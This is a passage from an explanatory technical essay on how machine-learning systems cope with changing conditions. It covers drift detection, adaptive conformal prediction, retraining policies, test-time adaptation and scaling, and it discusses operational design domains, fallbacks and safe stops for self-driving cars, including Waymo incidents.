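At the normal error rate, S tends to fall by 0.05 per prediction and keeps returning to zero. If the error rate rises, the delay before an alarm depends on how far it rises:

| New error rate | Average change in S per prediction | Typical delay (predictions) |
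|---|---|---|
| 8% | −0.02 | Alarm only by chance |
| 12% | +0.02 | 250 |
| 20% | +0.10 | 50 |
| 50% | +0.40 | 13 |

The test therefore detects a collapse quickly but can miss a small, lasting loss of accuracy. Raising λ to 10 would reduce false alarms but double the delays. The standard version uses the average error so far instead of the fixed 5%, so a slow rise in errors also raises the baseline.

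The test needs the correct answer, or label, for every prediction. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) notes that detectors of this kind assume each label arrives before the next prediction. A lane-change predictor gets its labels within seconds, because the car can observe what nearby cars do. In fraud detection, late labels would delay an alarm by weeks. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 observations, his own detector took 2,300 observations instead of 1,300 to find changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers.

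Prediction errors can also rise and fall within familiar traffic. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that the errors of two trajectory predictors fell into a low group and a high group. The high group made up between 6% and 42% of errors, depending on the predictor and dataset. Errors could switch between groups while the number of road users, their speeds and the look of the scene hardly changed. A single detection threshold would be too sensitive at busy intersections or too slow on highways. Their detector estimates which group the current errors belong to and adjusts its threshold. They report that this shortens detection delays and reduces false alarms.

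Results for the Page–Hinkley test differ between benchmarks. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets with artificial changes inserted. Page–Hinkley was among the worst, even after tuning. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) compared ten detectors at their default settings on 16 datasets. Page–Hinkley was slow but competitive overall because it raised few false alarms. ADWIN was fast and found more changes but raised more false alarms. The studies used different settings and scoring rules, which could explain why their results differ.

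Both studies found gradual changes harder to detect than abrupt ones. Cerqueira and colleagues also confirmed the weakness of monitoring inputs alone. One detector that monitored only inputs ranked first when they abruptly reordered the input columns, but close to last when they changed the labels of one class.

The model that a detector monitors can matter as much as the detector. On one data stream, Iovine and colleagues found that the detector DDM raised a false alarm about every 238,000 observations with one simple classifier and every 1,400 with another. Both benchmarks supplied labels immediately, so neither measures how a detector would perform at a bank, which has to wait for labels.

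### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each forecast a range that contains the true value with a chosen frequency. This frequency is called coverage, which here has a different meaning from the coverage of training data. Suppose an electricity forecaster has made 99 forecasts on held-out data, and the 90th smallest error is 2 GW. The developers then report each new forecast with a range of plus or minus 2 GW. This range has a 90% chance of containing the true demand, by the same reasoning as for MOON's alarm threshold.

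This works with any forecaster, but it requires new errors to resemble old ones. In a lockdown, most new errors could be larger than 2 GW. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the range after every forecast:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, and err_t is 1 if the last range missed the true value and 0 if it did not. The next range uses α_{t+1} in place of α, and a lower value makes the range wider. The step size γ controls how quickly α_t adapts. The paper's experiments use γ = 0.005. If α is 0.1, a miss then lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005.

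The method guarantees the average miss rate over time, whatever happens to the data. If α_t falls below zero, the range becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since every miss and hit moves α_t by a known amount, misses cannot outnumber their target share for long without pushing it out of these limits. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, this gives:

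|average miss rate − 0.1| ≤ (0.9 + γ)/(γT)

With γ = 0.005, average coverage is guaranteed to be within 1.8 percentage points of the target after 10,000 forecasts, but only within 18 points after 1,000. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. Its coverage stayed close to 90% over two-year periods, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed version failed.

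Adaptation can be slow, and it can end in a useless range. If the new errors are larger than any in the calibration data and the developers do not update those data, the range keeps missing the true value until α_t falls below zero. Starting from 0.1, this takes 23 misses in a row, and the range then includes every possible value. With γ = 0.05, it takes only three, but the range's width then varies more in normal conditions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives guarantees over shorter periods, even when the size of the shift is not known in advance. Like drift detectors that monitor errors, these methods also need the true value after each forecast.

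None of this guarantees safety in a particular case. Suppose a predictor repeatedly forecasts the positions of nine cars and then one pedestrian, and its range contains every car's true position but misses every pedestrian's. The nine hits raise α_t by a total of 0.0045, and the miss lowers it by the same amount. Average coverage is exactly 90%, so the update never makes a lasting correction and the range keeps missing pedestrians.

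## Retraining, broader training and restricted use

When a monitor detects a lasting change, engineers can retrain the model on newer data or let it adjust itself while in use. They can also prepare for changes by training the model on a wider range of conditions or by keeping the system out of conditions it cannot handle.

### Fixed schedules and triggers

Retraining replaces the learned parameters, so it can correct concept drift that changes in the running state cannot. A company can retrain on a fixed schedule, or wait until a drift detector or a rise in errors triggers it. According to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), the best schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the model's future performance. Suppose retraining costs £10,000, and mistakes cost an extra £200 a day for every day since the last retraining. With T days between retrainings,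 the average daily cost is about:

10,000/T + 100T

This gives £2,500 for T = 5, £2,000 for T = 10 and £3,333 for T = 30, so the company should retrain every ten days. The calculation assumes that the model gets worse at a steady rate. If it fails suddenly on an unpredictable day, a ten-day schedule leaves the broken model in use for five days on average. A good trigger should shorten that time.

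In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) tested this with a linear classifier on artificial streams of 10,000 examples. Halfway through each stream, the relation between inputs and answers changed abruptly, changed gradually or began to alternate every 1,000 examples. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and a retrained model went into use only after a delay of 11 to 520 examples. One retraining trigger fired when more than 27% of the last 200 predictions were wrong, and the other used the drift detector ADWIN. The table gives average accuracy after the change.

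| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error trigger | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN trigger | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did clearly better when the change was lasting, even if it was abrupt. The error trigger did slightly better when conditions alternated, but that difference could be due to chance.

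The triggers performed worse mainly because they used their retrainings poorly. With the shortest delay, the error trigger used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. Its 27% threshold was too close to the normal error rate, which Dasari measured at 23.8%. Over 200 predictions, chance alone gives the error rate a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it would exceed 27% roughly a seventh of the time without any drift. ADWIN had the opposite problem under gradual change, using only 30% of its retrainings because errors rose too slowly to trigger it.

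With the longest delay, the error trigger could not fire as often, so it still had retrainings left when the change came. Accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, about the same as with the fixed schedule. The schedule's lead over this trigger therefore depended largely on a badly set threshold and a retraining budget that could run out. A long delay can also leave part of a schedule's budget unused. If engineers plan to retrain every 500 examples but each new model takes 520 examples to deploy, they have to skip every other retraining.

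Dasari also considered the IEEE-CIS payment data that Ozechi used, but excluded it from the comparison. Between the first and second halves of the data, 190 of the 428 features had shifted, yet the classifier did not consistently get worse. A trigger based on inputs would have retrained it for little benefit. ADWIN, which monitored errors, used up its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

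Other results favour triggers. *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (2025) found that a fixed schedule often retrained when no significant drift had occurred, and that checking for drift first cost less. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) used a policy that learns when retraining is worthwhile. The policy outperformed a fixed schedule that retrained equally often, even though labels arrived late. Dasari's labels arrived immediately, which is unrealistic for fraud but should have helped the triggers. A schedule is therefore a safer default than a crude threshold, but a more careful trigger may outperform it.

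When Dasari let the classifier update itself after every label, none of 54 comparisons between retraining policies, including never retraining, showed a meaningful difference. A classifier that updates this way is no longer a limited-memory system, and it needs a steady supply of labels. Amekoe and colleagues found no overall advantage from continuous learning on data that included real bank transfers.

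### Old data, recent data and temporary changes

Retraining only on recent data fits a model to current conditions but can erase what it learned about rare ones. A fraud that thieves try about four times a year has a 37% chance of not appearing in any given three months. If a bank retrains in early December on payments from September to November, the training data also leaves out last year's Christmas shopping. Dasari found a small loss of this kind on loan data. The continuously updated classifier scored 71.5% with no retraining and 70.2% with retraining on a fixed schedule, because each retraining started over from a small recent set.

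A common compromise is to keep the old data but give them less weight. If the weight halves every six months, then each December, the previous December's payments count a quarter as much as new ones. This preserves some of the Christmas spending pattern, but it also slows the model's response to a lasting change.

Retraining can be harmful when a disturbance is temporary, because the new model may go into use just as the old conditions return. In Dasari's alternating streams, the fixed schedule raised accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points over never retraining, compared with about 21 points after a lasting change. Lengthening the delay from 11 examples to 520 lowered the schedule's accuracy by another 4.9 points, since more than half of each 1,000-example phase had passed before a new model went into use. Similarly, a load forecaster retrained on the first weeks of a lockdown could have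 learned to predict low demand just as demand was recovering.

Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the old model and running both on new data before they switch. They still need labels to tell which model is better, and a comparison made during the disturbance will favour the model trained on data from that period.

### Adaptation without labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model during use from the inputs alone. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, many of which contain batch normalisation layers. These rescale each internal feature x:

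z = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and γ and β are learned parameters. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in clear weather, and a pedestrian gives it a value of 12. With γ = 1 and β = 0, z is 1. If fog halves every value, the same pedestrian gives 6 and z becomes −2, which the next layer may treat as something other than a pedestrian. Using the mean and standard deviation in fog, which are 5 and 1, brings z back to 1.

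A widely used method called TENT works as follows:

1. The system collects a batch of new images, for example 200.
2. It computes each feature's mean and standard deviation in the batch and uses them in place of μ and σ.
3. It classifies the images and calculates the average entropy of its answers, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. With two classes, an answer of 70% to 30% has an entropy of 0.61, and one of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33.
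4. It changes γ and β by a small step that lowers the entropy, and keeps the new values for the next batch.

A simpler method replaces only the mean and standard deviation and keeps all learned parameters, including γ and β, fixed. The statistics then act as a kind of running state, whereas TENT learns while in use.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compared these methods on small photographs with 15 types of damage at five levels of severity.

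| Severity | No adaptation | New statistics only | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

From the mildest damage to the most severe, accuracy falls by 30 points without adaptation but by only 9 with TENT. Most of the benefit comes from the new statistics. Another method, EATA, is meant to make TENT's updates safer by skipping some images, including those with uncertain predictions. In this test, it gained only 0.1 points more than the new statistics alone.

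The gains behind this average varied widely by type of damage. TENT gained 28 points on noisy images but only 5 on the weather group, which includes fog, snow and frost and is the most relevant to cars. Each method also reduced accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted model was already right at least 90% of the time. Cars encounter mild changes like these far more often than severe ones.

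TENT can also collapse, because a model that gives every image the same answer with complete certainty has zero entropy. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reported this collapse on noisy photographs, where a classifier adapted by lowering entropy ended up putting nearly all images in one class. Some images produced unusually large updates, which may have caused the collapse.

*Adapt in the Wild* lists three reasons the new statistics can also fail: batches that are too small, batches with too much of one class, and batches that mix several kinds of shift. Suppose a feature is 8 for vehicles and 2 for pedestrians, with an average of 5 in a balanced batch. In a traffic jam, the batch contains only vehicles and the average becomes 8. Every vehicle then gets a normalised value of zero, which in training lay halfway between a vehicle and a pedestrian. If the batch is a single image and the feature has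 one value per image, the normalised value is zero whatever the image shows.

Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse when the type of damage changed every 32 batches in a stream of 256. But those batches presumably contained a mixture of classes, unlike successive frames from a car's camera.

A system can recover from a collapse by restoring its original parameters, much as resets helped CUT3R on long videos. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes one method that restores them at fixed intervals and proposes another, OriTTA, that restores them when the model's answers concentrate on a few classes. A real traffic jam can also concentrate the answers this way, so OriTTA tries to distinguish it from a collapse by checking the model's answers on a stored set with one input for each predicted class. OriTTA also adapts without batch statistics, using reference points it computes from the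 original model before use.

None of these methods can correct concept drift in general, because the inputs alone do not show that the right answers have changed. A fraud scorer could adjust to a surge in tiny charity donations without learning that thieves were making them.

### Simulated and generated scenes

Several remedies in earlier sections broaden a model's training before release. State passing trains a recurrent model on states that would otherwise arise only in long streams, and DAgger adds situations that a policy's own mistakes lead to. Developers of self-driving cars can use a simulator to add rare road scenes. They can simulate a child running out from behind a bus 10,000 times, with different speeds and distances, and they know the correct label every time.

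A training simulator must reproduce the features of real roads that affect driving. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, replayed human drives crashed in more than one case in six when a simple driver model controlled the other cars. A planner trained in that traffic could learn to avoid unrealistic dangers and miss real ones. Engineers also have to think of a scene before they can simulate it. A flooded road is an obvious choice, but few people would have thought of a pickup being towed backwards at an angle.

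Models trained on driving video can generate scenes without anyone designing them. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) describes one by Hu et al., trained on 4,700 hours of driving, whose videos improved with a larger model and more computing power for training. But realistic-looking videos can still show unrealistic behaviour. A generator that has seen few floods may show convincing water that never sweeps a car away. Similarly, the weather model that Sun and colleagues trained without strong storms predicted that strong storms would weaken.

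Adding rare scenes to the training data also raises the model's estimate of how often they occur. If floods appear in one real scene in 100,000 and developers raise the share to one in 100, they multiply the odds of a flood in the training data by about 1,000. This creates label shift between training and use. Unless developers correct for it, the car may mistake puddles for floods and brake.

### More driving data and larger models

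The alternative is to collect far more recordings. In many fields, error falls as a power of the amount of training data, which *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) writes as:

error ∝ x^c

Here x is the amount of data and c is a negative constant that depends on the problem. If c is −0.3, halving the error takes about ten times as much data. If c is −0.1, it takes about 1,000 times as much.

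Driving seems to follow this pattern. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that Baniodeh et al. (2025) found power-law improvements in a model that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path, and that Naumann et al. (2025) found closed-loop and open-loop scores both rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew by the same factor. In robotics, Lin et al. (2025) found nearly power-law gains as they added different environments and objects, along with better performance in settings absent from training. Of these results, the improvement in new settings is closest to what a robotaxi company needs when it enters a new city.

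These gains are mostly in average performance, which rare scenes barely affect. If a kind of scene occurs once in 100,000 miles, 10 million miles of recordings contain about 100 examples. Doubling the recordings adds 100 more, while searching a larger archive for that scene might add 1,000 with less effort. Zheng et al. (2024), cited in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), similarly found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding scenarios at random.

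Large pretrained driving models may learn more from the same recordings. One type, the vision-language-action model, is a network pretrained on images and text and then trained to output driving actions. The hope, as with time-series foundation models, is that pretraining will make up for gaps in the task data. For example, a model trained on many pictures of floods may recognise a flooded road even if the driving data contain none. Such a model learns slowly from recorded driving because each camera image comes with only a few numbers for steering and speed. *DriveVLA-W0* also trains the model to predict future images, which gives it much more to learn from, and reports that this increases the benefit of additional driving data.

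### Whether scale removes brittleness

Those who expect scale to remove brittleness can cite these steady gains and the image classifiers tested by D'Amour and colleagues. On heavily pixelated photographs, a larger model pretrained on many more images was almost three times as accurate as ResNet-50. If performance under unfamiliar conditions keeps rising with data and model size, the remaining sudden failures might become too rare to matter.

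Others argue that training at larger scale extends the range of situations a system can handle but doesn't remove the limit. Waymo has more driving data than almost anyone, yet its cars "keep encountering new and unexpected situations" as it expands to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Part of the increase in incidents would have happened anyway because the fleet grew from more than 2,500 cars (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026) to more than 4,000 (GSMinfo, *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Fast Company). With more cars on the road, total incidents could rise even if the rate per mile fell.

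Rare scenes could keep causing problems even with much more training data. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of scene that each occur once in a billion miles. Together they occur once in a million miles, so a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week meets two of them a week on average. If the training data cover 100 million miles, each kind has a 90% chance of being absent, and the fleet meets an average of 1.8 scenes a week of kinds missing from the data. With ten times as much data, the average is still 0.7 a week.

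This assumes that a car can handle only the kinds of scene it has seen in training. The disagreement is largely about how far that is true, and the evidence from earlier sections is mixed. Training on storms from one ocean helped a weather model with storms in another, but training on storms from outside the tropics did not. Predictors trained on the large Waymo set did worse on Argoverse 2 than predictors trained on fewer than half as many scenes from Argoverse 2 itself. Extra data seem to help most when they share the mechanism of the new case, so the variety of the data matters at least as much as the amount.

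### Stating where a system may operate

An operational design domain limits the conditions in which a system is used, without changing the model. New rules for automated vehicles rely heavily on this approach. The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted global rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft that one of the forum's working parties approved in January required manufacturers to describe the places, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic for which they designed the system, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Instead of setting numerical performance standards, the draft required manufacturers to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

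The rules do not bind every country yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month. But one part, draft UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a United Nations notice (2026) gives those countries six months from 30 July to object. It will become law unless more than a fifth of them do. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the United States takes part under a separate agreement, which leaves each country to decide through its own process what to adopt. Sidley writes that the United States has no comparable federal regulation and will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations.

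The European Union's binding *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* defines an automated driving feature as one designed for use within a stated domain. For automated valet parking, it caps the speed at 30 km/h and normally lets the system switch on only in a parking space or a designated handover area, after the system has checked that the conditions match its domain.

China published a mandatory safety standard for autonomous vehicles on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard requires manufacturers to tell users where and when the system can operate (China Daily, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

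A stated limit works only if the car or its operator can tell when the car has reached that limit. A car can check a city boundary or a speed limit against its map, and a company can suspend service when forecasters expect storms, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood. A flooded dip or a closed lane is harder to detect, because the car must recognise it with the same sensors and networks that the unfamiliar scene may mislead. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes partly because they sometimes failed to recognise the closures.

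False alarms are a problem here too. The EU rules for valet parking allow a car to continue if it only seemed to leave its domain, for example because of a brief error in its estimated position.

### Backup models and handover to people

When a system is used outside its domain, a simpler model could take over. Some results in earlier sections suggest this could help. Vela and colleagues' ridge regression stayed accurate when a neural network failed, and a simple model based on older official figures predicted flu better than Google Flu Trends. But simplicity is not enough, since Navarro and colleagues' naive predictor remained far worse than the learned ones even on unfamiliar roads.

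Suppose the main model's average error is 2 in familiar conditions and 10 in unfamiliar ones, which make up 5% of cases. A backup model's average error is 4 in both.

| Arrangement | Average error |
|---|---|
| Main model only | 2.40 |
| Backup only | 4.00 |
| Switching with perfect knowledge of the conditions | 2.10 |
| Switching with a monitor that catches half of unfamiliar cases, 1% false alarms | 2.27 |
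| The same monitor with 10% false alarms | 2.44 |

With 10% false alarms, the backup makes the average slightly worse because the system too often switches from a good model to a mediocre one. The backup might still be worthwhile if large errors cause disproportionate harm.

Handing control to a person requires even earlier recognition. A Level 3 car drives itself within its domain, but the user must take over when asked. If that takes ten seconds, a car at 65 mph travels about 290 m in that time. The car can give enough warning of a motorway exit on its map, but probably not of a sudden bank of fog. China's 2024 standard, the voluntary predecessor of the new one, required systems to respond when their operating conditions were about to lapse, according to Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024). The new standard also requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether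 drivers are ready to take over, China Daily reports.

People can fail as well. The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone, and the remote worker in Austin gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

### When a safe stop causes harm

If nobody takes over, the usual last resort is for the car to stop in the safest place it can reach. Regulators call this a minimal risk condition. China's standard requires a Level 3 car to do this when its user fails to respond. The EU requires it in valet parking when the system recognises misuse or damage.

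Engineers who assess each stop separately can miss the effect of many cars stopping for the same reason. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 0.1% chance of stopping in any hour. If the causes are independent, about one car stops per hour, and a tow truck can remove it. If one event disrupts them all, hundreds may stop within minutes and block the tow truck.

During the San Francisco power outage, robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, GSMinfo reports, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Most of the difficulty apparently came from requests for remote help rather than from the driving itself. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully, but some requested confirmation from remote workers, and a surge in these requests caused delays, according to Cyprus Mail. If the cars requested confirmation less often, fewer would wait, but more might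 cross when they should not.

On 4 July 2026, traffic, crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of battery power, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. The city now keeps robotaxis away from large events by marking off areas they may not enter, GSMinfo reports. Officials can do this for a fireworks display because they know the date in advance, but nobody could have done it for the blackout.
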